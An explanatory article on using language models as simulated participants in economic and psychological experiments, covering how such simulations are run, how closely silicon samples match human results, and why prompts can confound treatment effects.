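# Language models as simulated participants in behavioural experiments

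## What a simulated participant is and what it is used for

A behavioural experiment puts people in a controlled situation, often with a little money at stake, and records what they choose. Economists and psychologists use these experiments to study how people share, bargain, take risks and react to the wording of a question. Recruiting participants is slow and costs money. Since about 2022, researchers have also given the experiments' instructions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treated the output as a participant's answer.

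A *simulated participant* is a language model prompted to answer an experiment's questions as a participant would. A *silicon sample* is a set of simulated participants, usually with varied personal profiles, that a researcher uses in place of a human sample. Both terms apply whether or not the model's answers resemble those of real people.

Most experiments compare versions of a situation, called conditions. Under *random assignment*, chance decides which condition each participant gets, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The *treatment effect* is the difference in average outcome caused by assigning participants to one condition rather than another.

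### One run, step by step

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, splits a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A dictator who cared only about her own money would give nothing, but people give about 28% of the sum on average, according to a meta-study cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025).

To simulate a dictator with 20 dollars, a researcher writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a paper sceptical of the practice, divides such a prompt into a description of a person, a situation and a set of questions. The description, called the *persona prompt*, specifies who the simulated participant is. One persona in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) is Emily Wilson, a 35-year-old teacher in Sydney whose younger brother is studying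 to become a doctor. The prompt also tells the model to forget that it is an AI. The game's instructions come next, and for this example they might read: "You have 20 dollars. You may give any whole number of dollars to another participant, whom you will not meet. You keep the rest. Answer with one number."

The model then produces its answer in *tokens*, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. For each possible next token it computes a raw score, the *logit*. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them. The *temperature* is the setting that makes this draw more or less random. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

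$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the only answers with any real chance are "10", "8" and "5", with logits of 3, 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the model answers "10" about 67% of the time and "8" about 24%. At temperature 0.5 the figures are 87% and 12%, and at temperature 2 they are 51% and 31%. At temperature zero the answer is always "10". The researcher therefore learns little from a single "8", since the next draw from the same prompt may well be "10".

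When there are only a few possible answers, the researcher can read their probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling answers. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, did this for the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the recipient rejects the proposed split. They divided the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject" by the sum of the two. They call that sum the validity rate, because it is the chance that the model produces a usable answer. They reworded their prompts until the rate was close to 1 before looking at outcomes, to avoid tuning the wording towards the result they hoped for.

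In the dictator game, the researcher replaces Emily Wilson with another profile and runs the prompt again, repeating this for several hundred profiles to get a silicon sample for one condition. For the other condition, she adds a sentence to the prompt, say that the recipient will learn the dictator's first name. If 500 profiles give an average of 7.10 dollars without the sentence and 8.00 with it (invented figures), the estimated treatment effect is 0.90 dollars. She would normally assign each human participant to one version at random, because someone who has seen both may guess what the study is about. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a model has no memory of earlier runs unless the researcher puts them in the prompt. The same profile can therefore be used in both conditions.

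*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports such a comparison. Models played dictator games for stakes of 5 to 15 dollars in a sad or neutral mood condition, with several equivalent wordings of the instructions. The models that reason at length before answering gave more in the sad condition, as people also do.

Running ten thousand profiles instead of 500 is easy, but it only makes the estimate of the model's average more precise and does not bring that average closer to the human one. The average is also specific to one *configuration*, the full set of choices behind the simulation: model, settings, persona prompt, wording, order of options and answer format. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) highlights the choice of model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and the method of sampling answers on a scale, and careful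 researchers could differ on each of these.

### Three uses of one answer

Suppose a run ends in "I give 8 dollars." What this is evidence for depends on why the researcher ran the simulation.

If she wants to **predict people**, the 8 dollars are a forecast that participants with this profile, or a population of many such profiles, would give about that much. Only human data can confirm it. If the silicon sample averages 8 dollars and people average 5.60, the forecast is off by 2.40. A forecast can also get the average right but the spread wrong, for instance when every simulated participant gives 8 dollars while some people give nothing and the rest give half. It can even get both roughly right and still get the treatment effect wrong.

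A match with one set of human answers is limited evidence that a model can simulate people in other settings. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, imagine a prompt that instructs the model to offer a random amount between 6 and 9 dollars. It might reproduce the human answers to a 20-dollar game perfectly, but it would make no sense in a 5-dollar game. A prompt such as "you are self-interested but fair" could plausibly work in both. Their remedy is to test a prompt on a different game from the one used to choose it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* accepts that models and people often agree, but argues that simulation must break down in scenarios too far from the training data. If this is right, success on well-known experiments is a poor guide to new ones, which researchers would most like to predict.

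A model can predict people's behaviour without role play. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) gave a chatbot the instructions of dictator games that other scientists had run with people, 94 of them in the standard form, and told it to imagine a population of 1,000 people facing each decision. The model acts as a forecaster rather than a simulated participant, but researchers still check its predictions against human data in the same way.

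If the researcher is **testing a design**, the 8 dollars need not match what people would give. The answer shows that the instructions led to a choice within the permitted range and that the answer form could record it. A set of such answers shows whether choices cluster at zero or at half, which would leave little room for a treatment to change them. Simulated participants can also help reveal unclear wording. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a 5-dollar dictator game whose instructions say that respondents alone decide, and then that the other person "would need to accept your offer". Some readers may take this to mean that the recipient cannot refuse, while others may think that the recipient has to consent, which would turn the task into an ultimatum game. If simulated participants explain their gifts by the risk of a refusal, the researcher learns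 of the ambiguity before paying anyone.

Horton and colleagues call this sort of piloting the most obvious use of simulation. They say simulated data can also inform power calculations, which estimate how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and that models too inaccurate to predict people's behaviour may still be good enough for stress-testing a design. A simulated pilot fails if it misses a flaw that later causes problems for real participants, or if it leads the researcher to fix something that would not have caused them problems. For example, the pilot will miss confusing instructions if the model reads more carefully than people do.

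If she is **measuring the model's own choices**, she leaves out the persona. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describe the model only as a decision maker paired with another player, and require a whole number in reply. Her observation is then that the model gives away 8 dollars, or 40% of the money, under this prompt. The observation is not wrong just because people give 28%. But it is not a valid measure of a preference if the answer shifts when nothing relevant has changed. This matters even more when researchers use a model's choices to estimate quantities such as risk aversion.

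Einwiller and colleagues tested whether neutral changes in wording shifted how eight models, since superseded, played the dictator game. They used ten wordings and repeated each ten times. Most models centred on an even split, and the DeepSeek and Claude models hardly moved from it under any variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt expressed the sum in "BTC" than when it used the word "Bitcoin", which makes it hard to treat the amount given as a measure of generosity.

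The even split of 10 dollars out of 20 is a finding about those models, but it is easily misread as a prediction about people. As a prediction, it would miss the human average by 4.40 dollars. Conversely, a model whose own choices are erratic might predict people's choices well when given a suitable persona.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). They argued that a language model contains many biases, each tied to a kind of person, and that the right background text brings out the matching one. Most discussion at the time treated a model's bias as a single fixed property. Their term *algorithmic fidelity* means how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background within a model mirror those in human subgroups.

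They tested it on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. For every respondent in a large American election survey they wrote a short first-person backstory from that person's own answers, and recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete a sentence about voting with each candidate's name. In symbols, the share voting for a candidate is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B),$$

where $B$ stands for a backstory. The survey supplies $P(B)$, the mix of backgrounds in the population, and this corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample. The model supplies $P(V \mid B)$, and no choice of backstories will repair that part if it is wrong.

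For the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training data ended, the simulated and reported votes had a correlation of 0.94. Among pure independents, the correlation was 0.02. The backstories included party and ideology, which probably made much of the overall correlation easy to achieve. Independents are a harder test, although Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists expect any method to have difficulty predicting their votes. Argyle and colleagues claimed a match only for groups and did not expect the model to reproduce individuals.

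Aher and colleagues simulated classic experiments instead of surveys, because what people do sometimes contradicts what they say in surveys. Each persona was just a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Huang". The simulations reproduced several old findings, including Stanley Milgram's result that most people keep giving what they believe are electric shocks when an experimenter tells them to.

Aher and colleagues also had simulated participants estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Human guesses vary widely, though their median tends to be close to the correct value. With the newest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median estimate was exactly right on every question, and the middle half of the answers were identical. They named this the *hyper-accuracy distortion* and suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it.

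Later models still have this problem. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) reports that prompted models remembered too well to match human accuracy in a memory task, whatever the prompt. Overall accuracy fell to the human level when the researchers limited the models' memory, for instance by dropping pieces of information at random. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the small GPT-4.1-Nano simulated users better than the full GPT-4.1.

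In a paper first drafted in 2023, Horton and colleagues compare simulated participants to *Homo economicus*, the idealised person of economic theory. Economists have long assigned this person a budget, preferences and information, then deduced how the person would behave. Researchers can give a language model the same assignments in plain words and run it to see how it responds. Horton and colleagues call the model *Homo silicus*, and regard experiments on it as closer to theorising than to collecting data, with the results still to be confirmed in people.

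One of their tests used six dictator games with two options each, such as giving the other player 400 and keeping 600, or giving 700 and keeping 300. Without personas, four models chose quite differently from the original human subjects, even though the published study was almost certainly in the training data. Given a motive ("You only care about your own payoff"), the models followed it in nearly every game. The researchers then looked for the mixture of motives that best fitted the human choices, which for GPT-4o was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total payoff and 10% with equality. They tested the mixtures on two-stage games that they had not used for the fitting. Across the models, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixtures. That is a large improvement, but the share of players choosing an option was still typically off by about 30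 percentage points (the square root of 0.094 is about 0.31).

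## How closely silicon samples reproduce human results

Some researchers report that silicon samples predict the results of experiments about as well as human forecasters do. Others report that they get well-known findings wrong about half the time. Both can be right, because "agreement with human results" has at least five meanings. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of several messages raises support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. She could check:

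- whether an effect has the same direction as in people and is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce an effect that large in a sample of that size
- whether the effects correlate, so that the messages with large effects on people also have large effects in the simulation
- whether each effect has the same size
- whether the answers have the same distribution, with the same share of respondents at 20, at 50 and at 90
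- whether each simulated participant gives the same answer as the real individual it represents

Here are invented results for five messages, in points on her scale.

| Message | Effect on people | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| C | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| D | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| E | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The correlation between the two columns is above 0.999, and the same message ranks first in both. But every simulated effect is about twice the human one. The average error is 3.2 points, the same as if she had predicted that no message has any effect. This doesn't matter if she only wants to choose a message. But if she uses the simulated effects to decide how many people to recruit, she will recruit about a quarter of the number she needs, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

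### Ranking effects

The best evidence that simulated effects follow human ones comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, whose paper *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. They built an archive of 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 effects. The samples were nationally representative, and the original researchers had preregistered the studies, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to report only the large effects, so these results are a fairer test of simulation than a random selection of published findings.

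The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The persona prompts gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, according to the German newspaper taz (*Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*). Ashokkumar and colleagues then calculated treatment effects from the simulated answers. These predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts.

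A model can also produce a strong correlation by recalling study results from its training data. Many studies in the archive had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so Ashokkumar and colleagues could analyse them separately. The correlation remained high, which makes simple recall an unlikely explanation, although the training data will have included earlier experiments on similar topics. They also obtained high correlations from prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

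GPT-4 systematically overestimated the sizes of the effects, however, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the paper. Human forecasters also overestimate effect sizes, taz reports. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ.

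Correlations were lower in a second archive, which covered 15 megastudies and 606 effects, though they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same outcome, such as a dozen ways of encouraging vaccination. The drop probably has several causes. In an archive of unrelated experiments, a model can raise its correlation by predicting larger effects for topics that are easier to influence. Within a megastudy, it has to rank interventions that share an aim and may differ only slightly. When the true differences are small, chance variation in the human data also distorts the measured ranking, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. The megastudies also included field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey.

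Ashokkumar and colleagues used the archives to assess three applications: pilot testing, choosing which interventions to try, and identifying published effects that need replication. They conclude that language models can augment experimental methods, but the evidence on accuracy supports some of these uses better than others. Choosing among interventions depends mostly on their ranking, which GPT-4 often got right. The evidence is weaker for pilots that have to estimate the size of an effect, because GPT-4's size estimates were off by a factor of two. The ability to rank can also be used for harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, and Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such content may still be able to pick the most damaging items from a list.

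Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. However, all 70 experiments in the main archive were American surveys, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy in other countries or in experiments where participants interact or play for money.

### Effects that people do not show

Other teams have counted how often a simulation matches the original study on both the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) did this for 156 experiments in psychology and management. Their models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, as Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. For interaction effects, the range was 46% to 63%. An interaction is a treatment effect that differs between groups or circumstances, such as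 a message that persuades conservatives but not liberals.

An earlier test on media research, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), shows a wider gap. Simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 published main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions. The paper notes that interactions also replicate less often in people, partly because detecting them takes larger samples. Some of the simulations may therefore have failed to reproduce a finding because the original finding was false.

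Model size also affects how many experiments a model replicates. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports tests of 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, queues and supply. The largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, replicated seven, while the smallest, with 7 billion, replicated three. Nearly all the models replicated the newsvendor experiment, which tests how a product's profit affects the amount a seller orders before knowing the demand. Other experiments were difficult even for the strongest models.

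A replication rate of 75% or 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because published studies mostly report effects that their authors expected and found. If 85 of 100 hypotheses held up in people, a simulation that always produced a significant effect in the expected direction would score 85% without being able to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Whether a simulation can tell them apart is best tested on the other 15, where people showed no significant effect.

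The models in Cui and colleagues' study did poorly on this test. They produced significant effects where the original studies had found none, and their effects were often larger than the human ones. They also did worse on socially charged subjects such as race and gender. This may be because companies train their models to avoid offensive statements, so a simulated participant gives the approved answer where some real participants would not.

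The replication counts are reasonably consistent with the *Nature* study. If a model doubles effect sizes, many effects too weak to be significant in people will be significant in the simulation. A significant simulated effect is therefore weak evidence that people will show the same effect. Researchers can learn more by comparing several simulated effects to see which is largest.

### No single correction for size

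The error in simulated effects differs between models and between experiments. A researcher therefore cannot use human data once to establish a single correction, such as halving every estimate, and then apply it to all later simulations.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, turned 12 published studies into a text-based test for models called HumanStudy-Bench. It covers individual judgement, economic games and social psychology, and scores 45 hypotheses that later research with people supports. They tested ten models, each under four persona prompts: no description, an instruction to act as a human participant, demographic details, and a full life story. Each combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

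One of their two scores concerns the direction of effects. For each statistical test, they convert the human data into probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent, written $h_+$, $h_-$ and $h_0$. They do the same for the simulated data, giving $a_+$, $a_-$ and $a_0$. The score is the probability that both are in the same state:

$$\text{PAS} = h_+a_+ + h_-a_- + h_0a_0.$$

Suppose the human data make a positive effect 98% likely and no effect 2% likely, while the simulated data give 10% and 90%. The score is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 0.12. A significant simulated effect in the wrong direction would score close to zero, but it would count as a match if only significance were compared.

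About a quarter of the individual tests scored above 0.9 and 31% scored below 0.1, so the models tended to be either clearly right or clearly wrong. GPT-5 Nano with life stories had the highest average, 0.589. Success in one field did not carry over to another. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, when told to act as a participant, averaged 0.62 in social psychology and 0.26 in economic games. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one.

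The other score compares effect sizes. It equals 1 if every simulated effect matches its human counterpart, and it falls if the effects are ranked wrongly, too large or small on average, or too spread out. Without the weights that Liu and colleagues apply to the tests, the five carbon-tax messages above would score 0.47, despite their near-perfect correlation. The best configuration in HumanStudy-Bench reached 0.292. Even among effects with the correct direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. Overestimates were more common, but halving every simulated effect would worsen the many underestimates.

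Two examples show how the simulations went wrong. In a classic study of framing, people prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. Simulated participants often chose the sure option in both cases. In another study, students rated their peers as more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves by an average of 1.71 points. The median simulated gap was 0.63.

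Most of these studies are decades old and famous, so they were almost certainly in the models' training data. That exposure did not ensure good results, nor had it in the dictator games of Horton and colleagues.

More detailed persona prompts did not reliably help. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on the direction of effects for 15 hypotheses and worsened it for 15. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and eight of the ten models improved. Adding life stories as well made almost no difference on average, with gains on 15 hypotheses and losses on 11. Tuning a persona prompt on one experiment may therefore make it worse for the next.

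HumanStudy-Bench has only 12 studies, and several of its commercial models are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. A larger model did much better in the one experiment that Hoq and Weninger examined. In that experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, and the other also saw an AI-generated credibility label. Hoq and Weninger gave three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2) each participant's political affiliation, experimental condition, headlines and any available demographic details. They then ran the same statistical analysis on the human ratings and each model's ratings.

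People rated headlines that favoured their own political side 0.50 points higher than those that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and zero for Llama. Credibility labels shifted ratings in all three models, as they did in people, but by very different amounts. After setting aside the other factors in their analysis, Hoq and Weninger found that the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings for people, 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma and 16.8% for Llama. Relative to the remaining spread of the ratings, Llama's effect was about eight times the human one. Some of the excess may be due to the temperature setting of zero, which reduces the variation that doesn't come from the labels.

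Hoq and Weninger also calculated how much each label changed the ratings of each headline in each political group. Across 63 such combinations, the correlation with the human changes was 0.86 for GPT-5.2 and 0.85 for Gemma. But Gemma's changes were too small, while GPT-5.2's were close in size to the human ones. A correction factor that suits one model would therefore be wrong for the other, and a researcher with no human data could not calculate either.

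### Too little disagreement

Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, as Stanford University (2025) noted in a summary of research by Jacy Anthis and others. The variation in a silicon sample has two parts. Different profiles lead to different average answers, and the model's random draw produces different answers to the same profile. If $Y$ is the answer and $B$ the profile,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid B]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid B)\big].$$

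The first term is the spread between profiles, and the second is the average spread within a profile. Two real 35-year-old teachers from Sydney may disagree strongly, because their shared profile leaves out most of what shaped their opinions. A model tends to give both the typical answer for that profile, so the second term is too small. Raising the temperature can increase it, but the added variation is random, whereas the real teachers differ for reasons that may also affect how each responds to a treatment.

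One source of the problem is *instruction tuning*, the extra training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) studied it in *SimBench* by testing how well 45 models predicted the share of people who chose each answer in 20 datasets. The datasets range from moral dilemmas and economic choices to personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries.

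They compare distributions by the *total variation distance*, which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an even split between the options, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. The distance to an even split is 0.2. A model that predicts 82% for A is off by 0.12 and scores 40. A model that predicts A for everyone has identified the majority correctly, but it is off by 0.3 and scores −50. It would have done better to guess at random. (SimBench divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

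The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten fell below zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, since scores rose steadily with model size. Letting models reason for longer before answering did not help. The models did worst with groups defined by religion or ideology.

Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided. Hu and colleagues trace this to two opposing effects. Tuning makes a model better at following the instruction to predict a given group's answers, but it also makes the model concentrate on the most likely answer. This concentration does little harm when 95% of people choose the same option, but when people split three ways, it removes much of the variation the researcher wanted to measure.

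SimBench is also a somewhat generous test of silicon samples. Hu and colleagues asked the tuned models to state percentages for a whole group, after finding that this works better than reading the probabilities of the individual answers. A model may state that 30% of a group would choose B and still choose A nearly every time it plays a member of that group.

Compressed variation also inflates the *standardised* effects that many researchers report, because these divide the difference between conditions by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a message raises agreement by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, both in people and in a simulation, but the standard deviation is 1.5 among people and 0.5 among simulated participants. The standardised effect is then 0.13 for people and 0.40 for the simulation. With 200 participants in each condition, the test statistic is 1.3 for people,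 below the usual significance threshold of about 2, and 4.0 for the simulation. The simulation reproduces the change in agreement exactly, but its standardised effect is three times too large and is statistically significant when the human result is not. This could explain part of the inflation that Cui and colleagues observed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by training a model on human answers from past experiments. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. After training, their best model, a fairly small one with 14 billion parameters, matched human answer distributions 36% better in studies outside the training data. This improvement does not establish that the model's treatment effects are right, since these depend on the difference between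 two distributions.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A simulation can closely match human answers and still get a treatment effect wrong. Researchers often have no experimental results to compare a simulation with, so they check it against human answers from an ordinary survey or a control group. If the simulated answers look right, they trust the simulated treatment effects as well. Suppose average human support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 70 and 72 is 10 points too high in both conditions but gets the effect exactly right. Another that gives 60 and 66 is much closer to the human answers but triples the effect.

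Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often this happens in practice. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were given one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and an environmental action that took some effort, all converted to a 100-point scale. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated the participants from their real profiles. Li and Ji also fitted two ordinary regression models to the human data for comparison.

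The language models predicted individual answers about as well as the regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points against 23 to 24. But they missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, against a little over 4 for the regressions. Most of the error in an individual answer comes from differences between people that no profile captures. That error is much larger than the few points by which a message shifts the average, so accuracy on individual answers depends very little on whether the model got that shift right.

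Li and Ji found that choosing the most realistic prompt usually made estimates of treatment effects less accurate. They used only the control group to compare prompts, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The most realistic prompt, which showed the model answers from similar respondents, lowered the error in individual answers for all three models but raised the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which asked the model to work from a theory of how people's values shape their beliefs and norms, reduced the error in treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5 and 6 points overall. A researcher looking only at individual answers would not have consistently chosen that prompt.

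Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, so a simulation that reproduced a country's answers well was only slightly more likely to get its treatment effects right. Two further experiments on climate communication, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship.

The largest errors were in behaviour rather than attitudes. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and the prompt based on values raised it to 0.75. The models seem to have inferred behaviour from attitudes, as if people who became more worried would act accordingly. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case, the simulated effects on attitudes mostly fell, as they should, but the effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

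All three models were small, and the evidence concerns one subject. A larger model might do better on both kinds of error. Even then, checking its answers would not show whether the treatment prompt had also led the model to assume other changes, which could separately make the estimated effect wrong.

### Copies of real individuals

A *digital twin* is a simulated participant that represents one particular person, based on that person's interviews or past answers. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins from interviews with about 1,000 Americans. They reported that the twins reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook it. The 85% is therefore relative to people's own consistency, and is not the share of questions the twins answered correctly.

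People do not always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues therefore asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, and divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers where the twin matches the person}}{\text{share of answers that the person repeats}}.$$

Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again. A twin that is "85% as accurate" then matches only 68% of their answers. Dividing by consistency is fair, because we can't expect a twin to predict answers that people give more or less at random. But the ratio also needs a lower benchmark. If 60% of people choose the most popular answer to a typical question, a program that always gives the popular answer will match 60% of the time. That makes it "75% as accurate" without any information about individuals. Only the improvement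 from 75% to 85% would then be due to such information.

Predicting individuals accurately can conflict with reproducing a realistic spread of answers. If a third of the people with the same profile answer 0, a third 50 and a third 100, twins that all answer 50 have an average error of 33 points. Twins that answer 0, 50 and 100 at random in equal proportions reproduce the distribution exactly, but their average error is 44 points. A researcher who picks the prompt with the smallest individual error will therefore tend to choose one that makes people look too similar. She can avoid this only if her data contain information that distinguishes the people who answer 0 from those who answer 100.

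The Twin-2K-500 dataset, by Toubia and colleagues, is meant to supply data of this kind. It contains hundreds of answers from each participant and repeats some questions, so that researchers can measure people's consistency as well as the accuracy of their twins. But more information about each person has not yet solved the problem. In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a new study had found that digital twins still do not replicate the views of the people they represent.

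## How the prompt changes more than the treatment

Even a digital twin with hundreds of recorded answers omits most of a person's circumstances, such as which shop she uses or what she last paid for a soft drink, and a one-line profile omits nearly all of them. The model fills in the details it needs to answer after it has processed the whole prompt, including the treatment, so those details can change with the treatment. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that a simulated experiment can therefore go wrong even if the model has learned exactly how people behave.

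### Same profile, different circumstances

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola affects the share of people who buy it. She shows half of her participants a price of 5 dollars and the other half 8 dollars. Some participants shop where a rival brand costs 5 dollars, and others shop where it costs 8. These differences exist before the experiment starts, so random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of shoppers, even if the researcher has never thought about rival brands.

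Let $t$ be the treatment, $u$ a participant's unstated circumstances, and $f(t,u)$ the average outcome for people in circumstances $u$ who receive treatment $t$. For each treatment, the human experiment measures

$$\sum_u f(t,u)\,p(u).$$

In the simulation, the model has already seen $t$ when it fills in $u$, so the average becomes

$$\sum_u f(t,u)\,p(u \mid t).$$

This is *confounding*, in which a treatment changes together with something else that also affects the outcome. The resulting error is $\sum_u f(t,u)\,[p(u \mid t) - p(u)]$. It is zero if $u$ is independent of the treatment or does not affect the outcome.

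Here are invented purchase rates for the example.

| Price of Coca-Cola | Rival costs 5 dollars | Rival costs 8 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 50% | 80% |
| 8 dollars | 20% | 50% |

If half of the participants use each kind of shop, 65% buy at 5 dollars and 35% buy at 8, so the higher price lowers the purchase rate by 30 percentage points. Suppose the model reproduces all four rates exactly, but its simulated shops have a cheap rival 90% of the time when Coca-Cola costs 5 dollars and an expensive one 90% of the time when it costs 8. The simulated rates are then 53% and 47%, so the estimated effect is 6 points, a fifth of the true one.

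Horton and colleagues suggest running the same profile in both conditions. This balances only the details in the profile, which in this example do not include the rival's price.

The assumption about rivals is reasonable, because prices in real shops tend to move together and a model trained mostly on records of ordinary life will have learned this. But "the pack costs 8 dollars" can introduce two different questions. The first is what shoppers do if somebody sets the price to 8 dollars and changes nothing else, which statisticians write as $P(Y \mid do(D))$, where $Y$ is the purchase and $D$ the price. The second is what shoppers do when the price happens to be 8 dollars, written $P(Y \mid D)$.

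Gui and Toubia prove that no model can correctly answer both of two questions that have different correct answers but identical wording. They conclude that more capable models will not solve the problem while prompts stay ambiguous. The proof is sound, but a model that always read such prompts as questions about experiments would still suit experimenters and would mislead only people who meant the other question.

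Training on experimental data might produce such a model, but Gui and Toubia doubt that the lesson would transfer. For example, an experiment might randomise Coca-Cola's price while Pepsi stays at its usual price. A model trained on the results might learn that Coca-Cola's price carries no information about the rest of the market. That lesson is wrong when the next question is about a change in Pepsi's price, with Coca-Cola back at its usual price.

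### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia looked for these effects in grocery shopping. They chose a popular product from each of 40 categories and varied its price from zero to twice the regular price, in steps of 20%. They first had GPT-4o-mini play a customer and fill in blanks about the situation. As the price in the prompt rose, the model filled in higher values for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired.

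They then asked the model for purchase decisions, drawing 50 answers for each product at each price. For comparison, they surveyed 1,000 Americans, excluded nine under rules set in advance, and showed the rest every product at a random price. People's demand fell as the price rose, but simulated demand first rose and then fell, which would mean that a discount can reduce sales. This inverted U remained when they left out the price of zero.

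People might make some of the model's inferences too. A shopper who sees the 12-pack at $1.65, a fifth of its regular price, may suspect that something is wrong with it, and that suspicion is part of the price's real effect. Inferences about past prices are different, because today's price cannot change what she paid last month.

The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the model. Gui and Toubia acknowledge that each person answered 40 questions in a row, while the model answered each in a separate run. After a few absurdly cheap or expensive products, a person may well guess that the prices are arbitrary, whereas GPT-4o-mini had no earlier questions from which to infer this.

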